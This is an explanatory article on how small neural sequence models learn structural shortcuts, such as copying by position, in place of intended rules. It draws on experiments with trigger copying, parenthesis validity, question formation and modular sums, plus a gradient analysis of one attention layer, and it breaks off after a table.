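# Structural Shortcuts and Algorithmic Rules in Neural Sequence Models

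## What a structural shortcut is and when it conflicts with the rule

A structural shortcut is a way of answering from the layout of an input instead of from the rule that defines the correct answer. Layout can mean the position of a word, the length of a segment, the number of items in a list or the template that a text follows. Neural networks can learn to rely on these features because the layout and the rule give the same answers in many training sets. A network that relies on them does well on new examples that resemble its training data but makes mistakes when the layout changes. The clearest evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, where the experimenter chooses both the rule and the data. Structural shortcuts also occur in large language models, but their causes are much harder to isolate.

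### How sequence models learn

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program appends one predicted token and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Artificial tasks use the same process with a made-up vocabulary.

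The model's predictions depend on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A *loss* measures how badly the predictions fit the training examples. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when that probability is one, about 0.69 when the probability is one half, and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. *Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The correct answers affect training only through the loss. Researchers often repeat a run with several *seeds*, random numbers that fix the initial parameters, the order of the data or both, because runs that differ only in their seed can produce different networks.

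Most current language models are *transformers*, which rely on *attention*. At each position, an attention mechanism called a *head* scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the head in effect copies from it. The scores can depend on what a token is or where it is. Because a weighted average ignores order, most transformers give each token a *positional encoding*, a set of numbers that marks its place.

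A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and carries forward only a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates from the old state and the new token. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that a recurrent network therefore has to put anything it will need later into its state when the token arrives, whereas a transformer can go back over the whole sequence at every step and recompute whatever it needs.

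### The trigger-copying task

Kawata, Song and colleagues study a small task that shows the whole problem in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025). A special trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must output the token that followed its first occurrence. The remaining tokens are random filler. In the training data, the number of fillers before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The table shows a training sequence with three fillers in each place, above a test sequence of the same length with one filler in the first place and five in the second.

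| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | filler | filler | filler | trigger | answer | filler | filler | filler | trigger |
| Test | filler | trigger | answer | filler | filler | filler | filler | filler | trigger |

The *intended rule* is the procedure that defines the correct answer on every valid input, including inputs unlike the training data. In this task, the rule is to find the earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy the token after it. An attention mechanism that does this is an *induction head*. On the training sequence, copying the middle token works just as well, because the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. Copying the middle token is a *positional shortcut*, a structural shortcut that picks a token by its position alone. On the test sequence, the answer is at position 3, but the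 shortcut still returns the filler at position 5.

In general, suppose there are ℓ₁ fillers before the first trigger and ℓ₂ between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is then at position T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3, and the answer is at ℓ₁ + 2. The middle of the sequence is (T + 1)/2 = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2 + 2. This matches the answer's position exactly when ℓ₁ = ℓ₂. Otherwise, the shortcut is off by half the difference between the filler lengths.

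Rules that give the same answer on every training example are *coextensive* on the training data. A *conflict input* is one on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. Inputs with unequal fillers are nearly always conflict inputs, except when the filler in the middle happens to be the same token as the answer. In one of Kawata and colleagues' set-ups, with 14 tokens available as fillers and answers, that happens one time in 14, so a network that always copied the middle token would still score about 7% on inputs with unequal fillers.

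An input can also distinguish the rule from one shortcut but not from another. If every training sequence has exactly three fillers in each place, the data also fit "copy position 5", an even cruder shortcut than "copy the middle token". In a sequence with four fillers in each place, the trigger is at position 5 and the answer is at position 6. Copying position 5 now gives the trigger, which is wrong, but copying the middle token still gives the answer. A network that passes this test may therefore still be using the middle-token shortcut.

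Coextensive rules need not involve position. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the example of strings that consist of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training set contains every binary string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings makes no training error, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues reserve the word "shortcut" for a coextensive rule that also has a shorter description than the intended one. The definition of a structural shortcut does not depend on whether shortness explains what networks learn.

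### Shortcut learning

The trigger task is a small example of a much wider problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups failures from image recognition, language processing and game playing under the name *shortcut learning*. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to more challenging test conditions. An ordinary overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution (*in-distribution*), whereas a shortcut works on those and fails on examples from a different distribution (*out-of-distribution*). In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on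 new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once location no longer indicated category. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have been enough to sort the training pictures correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". This is a problem for photographs, where nobody can write down the intended rule. Trigger copying avoids it because the experimenter uses the rule to build the data.

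### Three uses of the word "shortcut"

The middle-token rule matches the intended rule on all of the training data, but much of the work on spurious correlations concerns features that match the rule often but not always. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to output whether the sum of five integers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. They built the training data so that the parity of the first integer agreed with the parity of the sum in a chosen fraction r of the examples. At r = 0.5, the first integer carries no information about the answer. At r = 0.9, its parity matches the answer in all but roughly 1,640 of the 16,384 training examples. This feature is positional in that the network has to read a fixed place, but it also depends on the value there. In a companion task, the feature was the parity of the largest integer, regardless of its position.

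In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use "shortcut" in a different sense. They mean a network that computes the states of an automaton, a machine that updates its state one symbol at a time, in far fewer layers than there are symbols. To decide whether a string holds an odd number of 1s, for example, a network can add up all the 1s at once and take the remainder on division by two, instead of updating a state at every symbol. Such an algorithm is correct on every input of the length it covers, so it is not a structural shortcut. Liu and colleagues do point out a case where the two meanings overlap. If a network has learned the odd-or-even step only for the counts that are common in its training data, it will get rare counts wrong. The partly learned algorithm then behaves like a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

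A claim that "transformers learn shortcuts" can therefore mean that they fail on some inputs, that they rely on a feature despite some evidence against it, or only that they compute the right answer in fewer steps.

### Conflict during training and conflict at test time

Whether the training loss penalizes a shortcut depends on whether the training data contain conflict inputs. In Chou and Hoang's task, the data contain such inputs for any r below one. When r = 0.9, a network that uses only the parity of the first integer does best by giving its guess a probability of 0.9, which leaves an average cross-entropy of about 0.33. A network that computes the sum can push the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and gradient descent acts on this difference.

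Penalizing a shortcut in the training loss does not guarantee that the network will stop using it. With the largest integer as the misleading feature and r = 0.9, none of Chou and Hoang's 30 runs of a one-layer, one-head transformer reached perfect accuracy on held-out conflict inputs, though two-layer networks often did. By the end of training, the gradient from the conflict examples in those one-layer networks was nearly nine times as large as the gradient from the other examples and pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. Since the other examples were nine times as numerous, the two gradients would roughly cancel, which may be why the networks' parameters stayed where they were. Although the loss penalized the shortcut throughout training, no small change in the parameters led from the shortcut to the rule.

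Trigger copying with equal fillers is different because no training example contradicts the middle-token rule. A network that copies the middle token and one that runs an induction head both have zero loss on every example if they are fully confident, so nothing pushes the parameters from one solution towards the other. More data of the same sort would not help, and held-out examples would not reveal the difference, since they have equal fillers too. The conflict appears only when someone tests the trained network on unequal fillers.

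The same situation arises outside sequence models. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. Depending on the noise and the number of samples, the two can be indistinguishable between −π and π, but they diverge between π and 3π. Cross-validation, the standard method of choosing between models by their performance on held-out data, does not settle which to use, because the held-out points come from the same interval as the training data.

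The data set, not the task, determines which kind of conflict occurs. If the trigger data include some sequences with unequal fillers, the middle-token rule starts to produce training errors. However, results from one kind of experiment should not be treated as results about the other. If a network keeps a shortcut that its training data contradict, either optimization failed to reach a better solution or the network lacked the capacity to represent one. If nothing in training contradicted the shortcut, using it caused no training errors to correct.

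### Inductive bias

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization method. Training data is on the list because the choice of examples determines which shortcuts are available. Their stars and moons example shows the role of architecture. A convolutional network could not have used location as their fully connected network did, because it applies the same detectors across the whole image. A bias need not determine the outcome completely. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group using algorithms whose building blocks vary from one random seed to the next. The inductive bias that researchers discuss most is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of trained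 networks to settle on functions that are simple by some stated measure.

In trigger copying, the easier rule depends on the architecture. When filler lengths vary, a recurrent network cannot tell where the middle of the sequence is until the second trigger arrives, so to copy the middle token it would have to hold about half of the sequence in its hidden state. The intended rule requires it to hold only the token after the first trigger. In a transformer, the intended rule tends to be harder. Copying the middle token takes a single lookup by position, whereas the intended rule uses an induction head, which typically takes two layers, one to record the previous token at each position and another to find the position whose previous token was the trigger. Kawata and colleagues wrote the previous token into the input at every position, so that a single layer could carry out either rule. These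 requirements can be worked out on paper, but finding out which rule a trained network follows takes an experiment.

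## How experiments reveal which rule a model has learned

To find out which rule a network has learned, an experimenter trains it on examples that fit several rules, then tests it on conflict inputs, where those rules give different answers, to see which rule its answers match. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, explain the logic with a quiz question. If f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? It is 6 if f is constant, 7 if f adds three and 8 if f doubles its input. Nothing in the question favours one of these functions, so a network's answer reveals its inductive bias.

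The simplest experiment uses two rules that give the same output for every training example but different outputs for at least one held-out input. After training, the experimenter runs the network on the inputs where the rules disagree and records whether each output matches the first rule, the second or neither. Image recognition researchers run similar tests using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

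Outputs that match neither rule need a separate count. A network might produce nonsense on every conflict input because the inputs are unfamiliar. If the experimenter recorded only how often the network followed the intended rule, it would score zero, the same as a network that always used the shortcut.

### Why in-distribution accuracy cannot settle the question

Two rules can agree on every held-out example from the training distribution, as they do in the trigger task of Kawata and colleagues. A model that had learned either rule would then get a perfect score on those examples, so the score cannot show which rule it learned.

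In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under a nesting rule, it must also never have more closing than opening parentheses at any point, reading from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a good score on such strings could not show which rule a model had learned. The conflict strings satisfied only the counting rule. They had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an improper order, such as `())(`, where the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

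All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind, but they differed on the conflict strings. One group accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A small third group accepted a string whenever its first symbol was an opening parenthesis, which the experimenters had not planned for.

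These networks cannot have relied on the first symbol for ordinary strings, because that heuristic accepts every valid string but also half of the invalid ones, and so would score only 75% on a balanced test set. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. It determined the answers only in one-layer networks trained without *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the parameters. A conflict input therefore shows which rule a network applies to that input, but not necessarily which rule it used on its training data. Assuming that the two are the same is usually reasonable, but was wrong here.

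Another weakness of the test is that a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would also score 100% for nesting, because the nesting rule rejects every conflict string. Evidence from inside the networks makes this explanation less likely. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the conflict strings. But disabling some kinds of these heads made networks more likely to follow the nesting rule. The attention patterns helped predict which rule a network would follow, but they didn't show how the network carried it out. The researchers also needed the conflict strings to establish that the patterns had any predictive value.

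### Description length as a measure of bias

Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared three kinds of network that were standard in 2020 for turning one sequence into another: LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers. *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks) are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory. *Convolutional networks* apply the same small detectors all along the sequence. Most of the networks tested had one layer for reading the input and one for writing the output. They learned from between one and 76 examples, and each set-up was run with 100 random seeds.

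There were four tasks:

- In the counting task, the only training example turns a string of *l* copies of `a` into *l* copies of `b`. Given a string of a different length, a network that counts will match the new length, while one that has memorized will still write *l* copies.
- The arithmetic task also has one example, in which *l* copies of `a` become 2*l* copies of `b`. If ten become twenty, then twelve should become 24 by multiplication, 22 by addition or 20 by memorization.
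- The hierarchy task has four examples, each with one symbol between two runs of four identical symbols, such as `aaaabaaaa`. The correct output is the symbol in between. A hierarchical rule peels off matching pairs from the outside until only the middle symbol is left, and a linear rule takes the fifth symbol. The test strings have shorter or longer runs.
- In the composition task, 40 symbols each have their own output symbol, and a modifier meaning "thrice" triples the output. Training shows the modifier with 6, 24 or 36 of the symbols, and the test uses it with the remaining ones. A network that composes will write three copies, and one that has memorized will write only one.

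The simplest score is the *fraction of perfect agreement*, the share of seeds whose outputs follow a given rule on every held-out input. It is easy to understand but crude, because a network that follows a rule on all but one input counts the same as one that never follows it. When no seed follows any rule perfectly, every rule scores zero, so the score cannot show which rule the networks' outputs fit best.

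Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore added *description length*, which measures how cheaply a network can encode the answers that a rule gives. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of an untrained network. Both have all the inputs, but only the sender has the outputs. The sender transmits the training outputs first, and both sides train their copies on them. The sender then transmits the outputs that a candidate rule gives on the held-out inputs, in small blocks. After each block, both sides retrain from the same starting point on everything sent so far. An output to which the current network gives probability p costs −ln p, in units called *nats*, so an expected output is cheap and a surprising one is expensive. When the outputs go one at a time, the total is

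L = c − Σₜ ln pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ),

where yₜ is the rule's output for the held-out input xₜ, pₜ₋₁ is the probability from the network trained on everything before it, and c is the cost of the training outputs. Since c is the same for every rule, it drops out of the comparison. The rule with the smaller L is the one towards which the network is biased.

For example, suppose the trained network gives probability 0.9 to the output that counting requires and 0.05 to the memorized output. The loss on the first held-out answer is 0.11 nats if the answer follows the counting rule and 3.00 nats if it follows memorization. The loss on later answers also depends on how quickly the network learns the rule. If it picks up the rule after one or two held-out answers, later answers add little to the total loss, but if it has to learn the rule case by case, every answer adds more.

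Description length can reveal a bias even when few models follow either rule perfectly. In the hierarchy task, only 5% of the LSTMs without attention followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, and none followed the linear rule. But the description lengths were 31 nats for the hierarchical rule and 62 for the linear one, which shows a clear bias toward the hierarchical rule. The table gives the preferences that Kharitonov and Chaabouni found.

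| Task | LSTMs | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Memorized at length 10, counted at 20 and above | Memorized | Memorized |
| Arithmetic | Varied at length 5, leaned towards adding at 10, multiplied at 15 and 20 | Memorized | Memorized |
| Hierarchy | Hierarchical | Linear | Hierarchical |
| Composition | Memorized with 6 or 24 examples, nearly even with 36 | Memorized with 6 examples, composed with 24 or 36 | Memorized |

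After training on a single example of length 40, at least 99% of the LSTMs, each started from a different random seed, counted perfectly. In the arithmetic task, 98% of the LSTMs with attention multiplied perfectly after seeing one string of 20 symbols become 40. When the training string had only five symbols, most of them memorized instead. Even for one architecture and one task, the rule a network learned could depend on the length of its training example.

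Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that a learner tends to follow the rule with the shorter description length, which they treated as the simplest. However, the network supplies the probabilities in L, so a short description length means that the rule is easy for that network to learn. Description length therefore measures the network's preference without explaining it. It also covers only the rules that the experimenter thinks to include, and one was missing in the hierarchy task.

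### The counting rule that the test missed

In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) pointed out that the four training examples in the hierarchy task also fit a counting rule that outputs the least frequent symbol present in the string. That symbol is `b` in `aaaabaaaa` and `a` in `aaaaaaaaa`, where no other symbol occurs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test strings still had equal runs on either side of the middle symbol, so the middle symbol was also the rarest. The counting and hierarchical rules therefore gave the same output on every test string, so their description lengths had to be the same.

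Wilson and Frank distinguished between the rules by moving the odd symbol away from the middle. The table works through three of the strings their test allowed.

| String | Hierarchical rule (middle symbol) | Linear rule (fifth symbol) | Counting rule (rarest symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aabaa` | b | a | b |
| `abaaa` | a | a | b |
| `aaaab` | a | b | b |

The string `aabaa`, from the original test, exposes a network that takes the fifth symbol, but it cannot distinguish the hierarchical rule from counting. On `abaaa`, only the counting rule gives `b`. The pattern of answers over several strings can separate all three rules, but no single string can, because there are only two possible outputs and at least two of the rules must share one.

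With the original training data and settings, 79% of Wilson and Frank's transformers followed the counting rule on every test string, and none followed the hierarchical rule on every string. The convolutional networks still preferred the linear rule, and 84% followed it on every string. No LSTM followed any of the three rules perfectly, but where the hierarchical and linear rules disagreed, the LSTMs gave the hierarchical answer more often. A network following the counting rule would also have produced the transformer outputs that Kharitonov and Chaabouni had classified as hierarchical.

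Wilson and Frank then tried to push the networks towards a hierarchical rule with richer data. They trained them on 40 mirror-image strings of 3 to 11 symbols. No rule based on a fixed position could fit these strings, but the middle symbol was still the rarest in every string that contained both symbols. All 100 transformers now counted perfectly. Making short strings more common than long ones, as a recursive process would, reduced this only to 95%.

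Finally, they added brackets to mark the structure, so that `babab` became `[b[a[b]a]b]`. The share of transformers that counted perfectly fell to 70% with the first set of strings and 18% with the second, but still none was perfectly hierarchical. Many convolutional networks now gave the hierarchical answer every time. However, the brackets created another shortcut, since the middle symbol was the only one with an opening bracket just before it and a closing bracket just after it. A network could find it without representing any nesting, so this success did not show that the convolutional networks had learned the hierarchy.

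Wilson and Frank trained tiny networks from scratch on 4 or 40 strings. Their experiment undermines the earlier evidence that transformers start out with a hierarchical bias, but they did not conclude that transformers in general cannot learn hierarchy. They note that large pretrained transformers do well on linguistic tests of hierarchical structure.

### Question formation

The best-known version of this design uses English grammar. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on examples that fit two rules, moving the main clause's auxiliary or moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules produce different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." Moving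 the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

Moving the first auxiliary is a structural shortcut, but not a purely positional one, because the network has to recognize auxiliaries to pick the first. McCoy and colleagues varied the position of the main auxiliary, so always moving the word at a fixed position would not work. The training data also included sentences like the one about the zebras that don't dance, but only with an instruction to copy them unchanged, so the networks had no examples of turning such sentences into questions.

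Most networks rarely produced a whole question exactly as either rule required, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which identifies the auxiliary the network moved, and left out sentences where the two auxiliaries were the same. For most kinds of network, more than 98% of the outputs began with one of the two auxiliaries, so a low score for the main-auxiliary rule could count as evidence for the first-auxiliary rule and not just as a sign of confusion.

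Again, equally accurate models differed in the rule they applied. Three types of recurrent network with content-based attention had a median accuracy of 100% on new sentences of the training kind. On the conflict sentences, the median share of questions that began with the main auxiliary was 64% for simple recurrent networks, 17% for gated recurrent units and 1% for LSTMs. The share also varied with the seed, ranging from 17% to 90% among the simple recurrent networks.

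McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs tended to follow the linear rule, whereas Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tended to follow the hierarchical one. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. They used a rate of 0.5, while McCoy and colleagues used 0.1, and in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's task lower rates moved the networks towards linear answers. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. At the least, an inductive bias measured in such an experiment reflects the whole training set-up, not just the architecture.

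### Two-peaked outcomes across seeds

Later studies of question formation used transformers and reported the result of each run. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the question examples ambiguous but changed the sentences that the network only had to copy. Some training sets included *centre-embedded* sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the zebra example. When the copying examples included no such sentences, or there were no copying examples, none of 50 seeds produced a network that learned to move the main auxiliary. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, most seeds did. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 100% in every condition.

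In some runs, accuracy on the conflict sentences rose and fell during training while in-distribution accuracy stayed steady, so the apparent rule depended on when training stopped. In the runs that settled, accuracy on the conflict sentences ended at either 0% or 100%.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at this spread, using 80 seeds per configuration and varying the proportion of centre-embedded sentences in the data. When the proportion reached 10%, average accuracy on the conflict sentences jumped from near zero to about 80%. This average combined two separate groups of runs, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Raising the proportion of centre-embedded sentences made the main-auxiliary rule more likely, but some runs moved the first auxiliary even when the proportion was 100%.

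An intermediate average can also arise because each network applies a rule inconsistently. When 90% of the sentences favoured the main-auxiliary rule, three-layer networks formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues think these networks were too small to learn either rule systematically. Six-layer networks trained on the same mixture split into a large group at 100% and a smaller one at 0%. Only the distribution over seeds distinguishes inconsistency within networks from disagreement between consistent ones. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split was not just a product of marking answers right or wrong.

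Zhao and colleagues found similar variation between runs in pretrained language models. Training such a model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter model to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored near zero. This shows that chance can decide whether a pretrained model recovers a skill. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the failed runs had not learned a different rule that fitted the questions.

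### Safeguards for synthetic tasks

An experimenter who writes the intended rule into the data can still overlook an easier way to fit that data. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) recommends a way to avoid this, based on three of the preprint's own tasks that went wrong. In one, a network could copy a single token instead of combining several. In another, repeating cycles in the data revealed the answers. In the third, which Dong describes in most detail, small transformers had to add numbers.

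In the adding task, tokens stood for numbers from 0 to 63. At randomly chosen positions, the token was the remainder when the sum of the previous K tokens was divided by 64. Dong tested how much longer a network takes to learn the sum when K is larger. Learning took about 300 steps for K = 2 and 1,738 for K = 3, but only 1,175 for K = 4. The drop at K = 4 is odd if the networks were adding more terms each time.

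The explanation lies in what happens when two neighbouring positions both hold sums. Write sₜ for the token at position t. Then sₜ is the sum of the tokens from sₜ₋₁ back to sₜ₋ₖ, and sₜ₋₁ is the sum of those from sₜ₋₂ back to sₜ₋ₖ₋₁. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels nearly everything and leaves

sₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋ₖ₋₁.

Suppose each token is the sum of the previous K tokens. A shortcut can predict the next token by doubling the last token and subtracting the one K + 1 positions before the prediction, so it needs only two earlier tokens, however large K is. With K = 3, a sequence that begins 5, 2, 7 continues with 14 and then 2 + 7 + 14 = 23. The shortcut also gives 2 × 14 − 5 = 23. But if an arbitrary token, say 30, replaces the 14, the true sum at the next position is 2 + 7 + 30 = 39, while the shortcut gives 2 × 30 − 5 = 55.

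Dong had been scoring the networks on sequences in which every position held a sum, where the two methods agree. The methods differ on sums that follow an ordinary token. When tested on those sums, the networks were nearly as accurate as elsewhere for K = 2, but for K = 4 they scored 1.5%, about what random guessing would give. Dong withdrew the measurements for K = 3 and above because they recorded how long the networks took to learn the shortcut. The training data included some sums that followed ordinary tokens, so the loss penalized the shortcut, but the networks learned it anyway. The lesson for experimental design does not depend on the preprint's wider theory of how fast networks learn, because anyone can check the subtraction.

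Dong's first recommendation is to look for such identities before training, especially ones that connect the answers at nearby positions. The same search should cover other simple rules. For a sequence task, these should include at least rules based on fixed positions, positions counted from the end, the middle position, the first or last token of a given kind, the most and least frequent tokens, and total length. Running each candidate on the training set shows which ones fit it perfectly. This search would have found Wilson and Frank's counting rule.

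The second recommendation is to build test inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and to report the score for each rule separately. If these inputs make up a tenth of the test set, a network that uses only the shortcut will score 90% overall even though it gets all of them wrong.

Comparing scores across conditions requires comparable test sets. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's composition task, more training examples with "thrice" left fewer symbols for the test, 34 in one condition and 4 in another. Suppose a network gets each test item right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It has a 66% chance of a perfect score on 4 items but a 3% chance on 34, so perfect scores would become more common with more training examples even if the network had not improved. Wilson and Frank used the same test in every condition and widened the range of answers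 they looked for. Only 3 of their 300 convolutional networks then followed any single pattern throughout, and none of the LSTMs or transformers did.

A wrong answer on a conflict input need not come from the shortcut, either. Wilson and Frank also trained networks on written commands for a robot, leaving out every command in which "twice" or "thrice" applied to "jump". The networks handled most of the omitted commands correctly but tended to do worse when "jump" came directly before "twice" or "thrice", although those commands looked simpler. Wilson and Frank suspect that the unfamiliar word pairs caused this. Researchers can check for this by including test inputs that are just as unfamiliar but on which the rules agree. If a network fails on those as well, its errors on the conflict inputs are weak evidence of which rule it follows.

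Dong's third recommendation is to prefer tasks that provably have no shortcut. In the replacement for the adding task, the network reads random bits and has to report whether the number of 1s at K particular places is odd or even. A network that uses all but one of those bits still has only a 50% chance of being right. Gaps between the questions keep earlier answers from helping with later ones. Such a task is useful for studying how a network learns a rule, but to study whether a network learns a rule or a shortcut, the experimenter has to leave one shortcut in on purpose and exclude the others as far as possible.

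Experimenters need to train a model with several random seeds because each run shows only one of the possible outcomes. If a fifth of all runs end with the shortcut, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five runs will (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run in twenty, an experimenter needs 59 seeds. That many runs are practical for the small networks in these experiments but rarely for a large language model.

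## How training can favour position over content

The training loss does not distinguish the induction head from the middle-token shortcut, so something else must determine which one a network learns. Kawata and colleagues studied the first steps of gradient descent in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. They found that the outcome depends on how much the filler length varies across training sequences. The network needs a separate positional association for each filler length, but sequences of every length strengthen the same content association. The network therefore tends to learn the positional shortcut when the training data contain only a few filler lengths, and the induction head when they contain many.

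### A network trained for two steps

For each training sequence, the experimenter draws a length ℓ from a chosen distribution q(ℓ) and uses it for both groups of fillers. The vocabulary has N tokens, n of which can serve as triggers, and each sequence uses one trigger. In test sequences, the two groups can have any lengths that fit within the maximum sequence length. Kawata and colleagues count a network as generalizing only if its most probable token is correct on every such sequence.

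The network has a single attention layer. Its input at each position has three blocks of numbers, which encode the position, the token there and the token just before it. Each block is *one-hot*, meaning that one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. One-hot codes carry no information about nearness, so the codes for positions 5 and 6 are no more alike than those for positions 5 and 50.

Write xₜ for the input at position t, and T for the position of the second trigger, where the network has to make its prediction. The network computes

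sₜ = xₜᵀ A x_T,  a = softmax(s),  output = V Σₜ aₜ xₜ.

*Softmax* turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Training adjusts the attention matrix A and the value matrix V. Each entry of A connects one feature of the final position with one feature of an earlier position. One entry, part of the positional shortcut, raises the score of position 5 whenever the final position is 9. When the final token is a given trigger, another entry raises the score of any position just after an earlier copy of that trigger, as an induction head does.

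Both matrices start at zero. Training takes one large gradient step on V, then one on A, using separate examples.

During the step on V, all the attention scores are still zero, so every position gets the same weight, 1/T. The answer token always occurs at position ℓ + 2 and again in the previous-token block at position ℓ + 3, so a token is more common in sequences where it is the answer than in other sequences. Because of this correlation, the step makes V copy whichever token the attention selects, by raising that token's probability, but V does not determine which position the attention selects.

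When the value matrix copies tokens, more attention to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 would raise the probability of the right answer. The gradient step on A therefore strengthens the entries that connect the features of those two positions with the features of the final one. Entries that involve the answer token stay small because that token differs from sequence to sequence. The features that recur across sequences are the positions and the trigger, which appears both at the end of the sequence and just before the answer.

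### The positional term and the content term

Suppose that every training sequence has the same filler length ℓ and the same trigger w. Let p(i) be the code for position i, e(w) the code for w as the current token and f(w) the code for w as the previous token. Apart from some cross terms, the attention matrix after training is roughly proportional to

(1/T) { [p(ℓ+2) + p(ℓ+3)] p(T)ᵀ + f(w) e(w)ᵀ }.

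The positional term, which contains the p's, directs attention from position T to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, whatever tokens are there. The content term, which contains f and e, directs attention from the trigger to any position that follows an earlier copy of the trigger. A single gradient step produces both mechanisms because both would reduce the loss.

The positional and content terms support different answers on a conflict input. Suppose a network is trained on sequences with three fillers before the first trigger and three after the answer, then tested on a sequence with one filler before the first trigger and five after the answer. The second trigger is at position 9 in both cases. The positional term raises the scores of positions 5 and 6. In the test sequence, position 5 holds a filler and the previous-token block at position 6 holds the same filler, so both positions support the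 same wrong answer. The content term raises the score of position 3, which holds the right answer and is the only position that follows a trigger.

The sizes of the two steps multiply all the scores. When the multiplier is large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, so a modest advantage for one term determines the output. A network that fails the test may therefore contain a working induction head that is weaker than the shortcut.

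When the filler length varies, the matrix becomes an average over lengths. With T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3 for the position of the second trigger, it is roughly

Σ [q(ℓ)/T(ℓ)] [p(ℓ+2) + p(ℓ+3)] p(T(ℓ))ᵀ + [Σ q(ℓ)/T(ℓ)] f(w) e(w)ᵀ,

where both sums run over the filler lengths. In the positional term, every length has its own pair of codes. Sequences with three fillers connect position 9 with position 5, those with four connect 11 with 6, and those with five connect 13 with 7. None of these links helps with any other length. The content term has the same codes for all lengths, so the contributions add up in one place.

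Training favours position more when there are more possible triggers. Every example strengthens the same positional link, but an example with trigger w strengthens only the content link for w. With n equally common triggers, each content link is only 1/n as strong as it would be with one trigger.

The table gives the two scores for the conflict input above, with two possible triggers, and omits the common multiplier and the cross terms. The shortcut's score is q(3)/9, and the answer's score is half the average of 1/T(ℓ) over the training lengths.

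| Filler lengths in training | Score of position 5 (shortcut) | Score of position 3 (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.019 | 0.038 |

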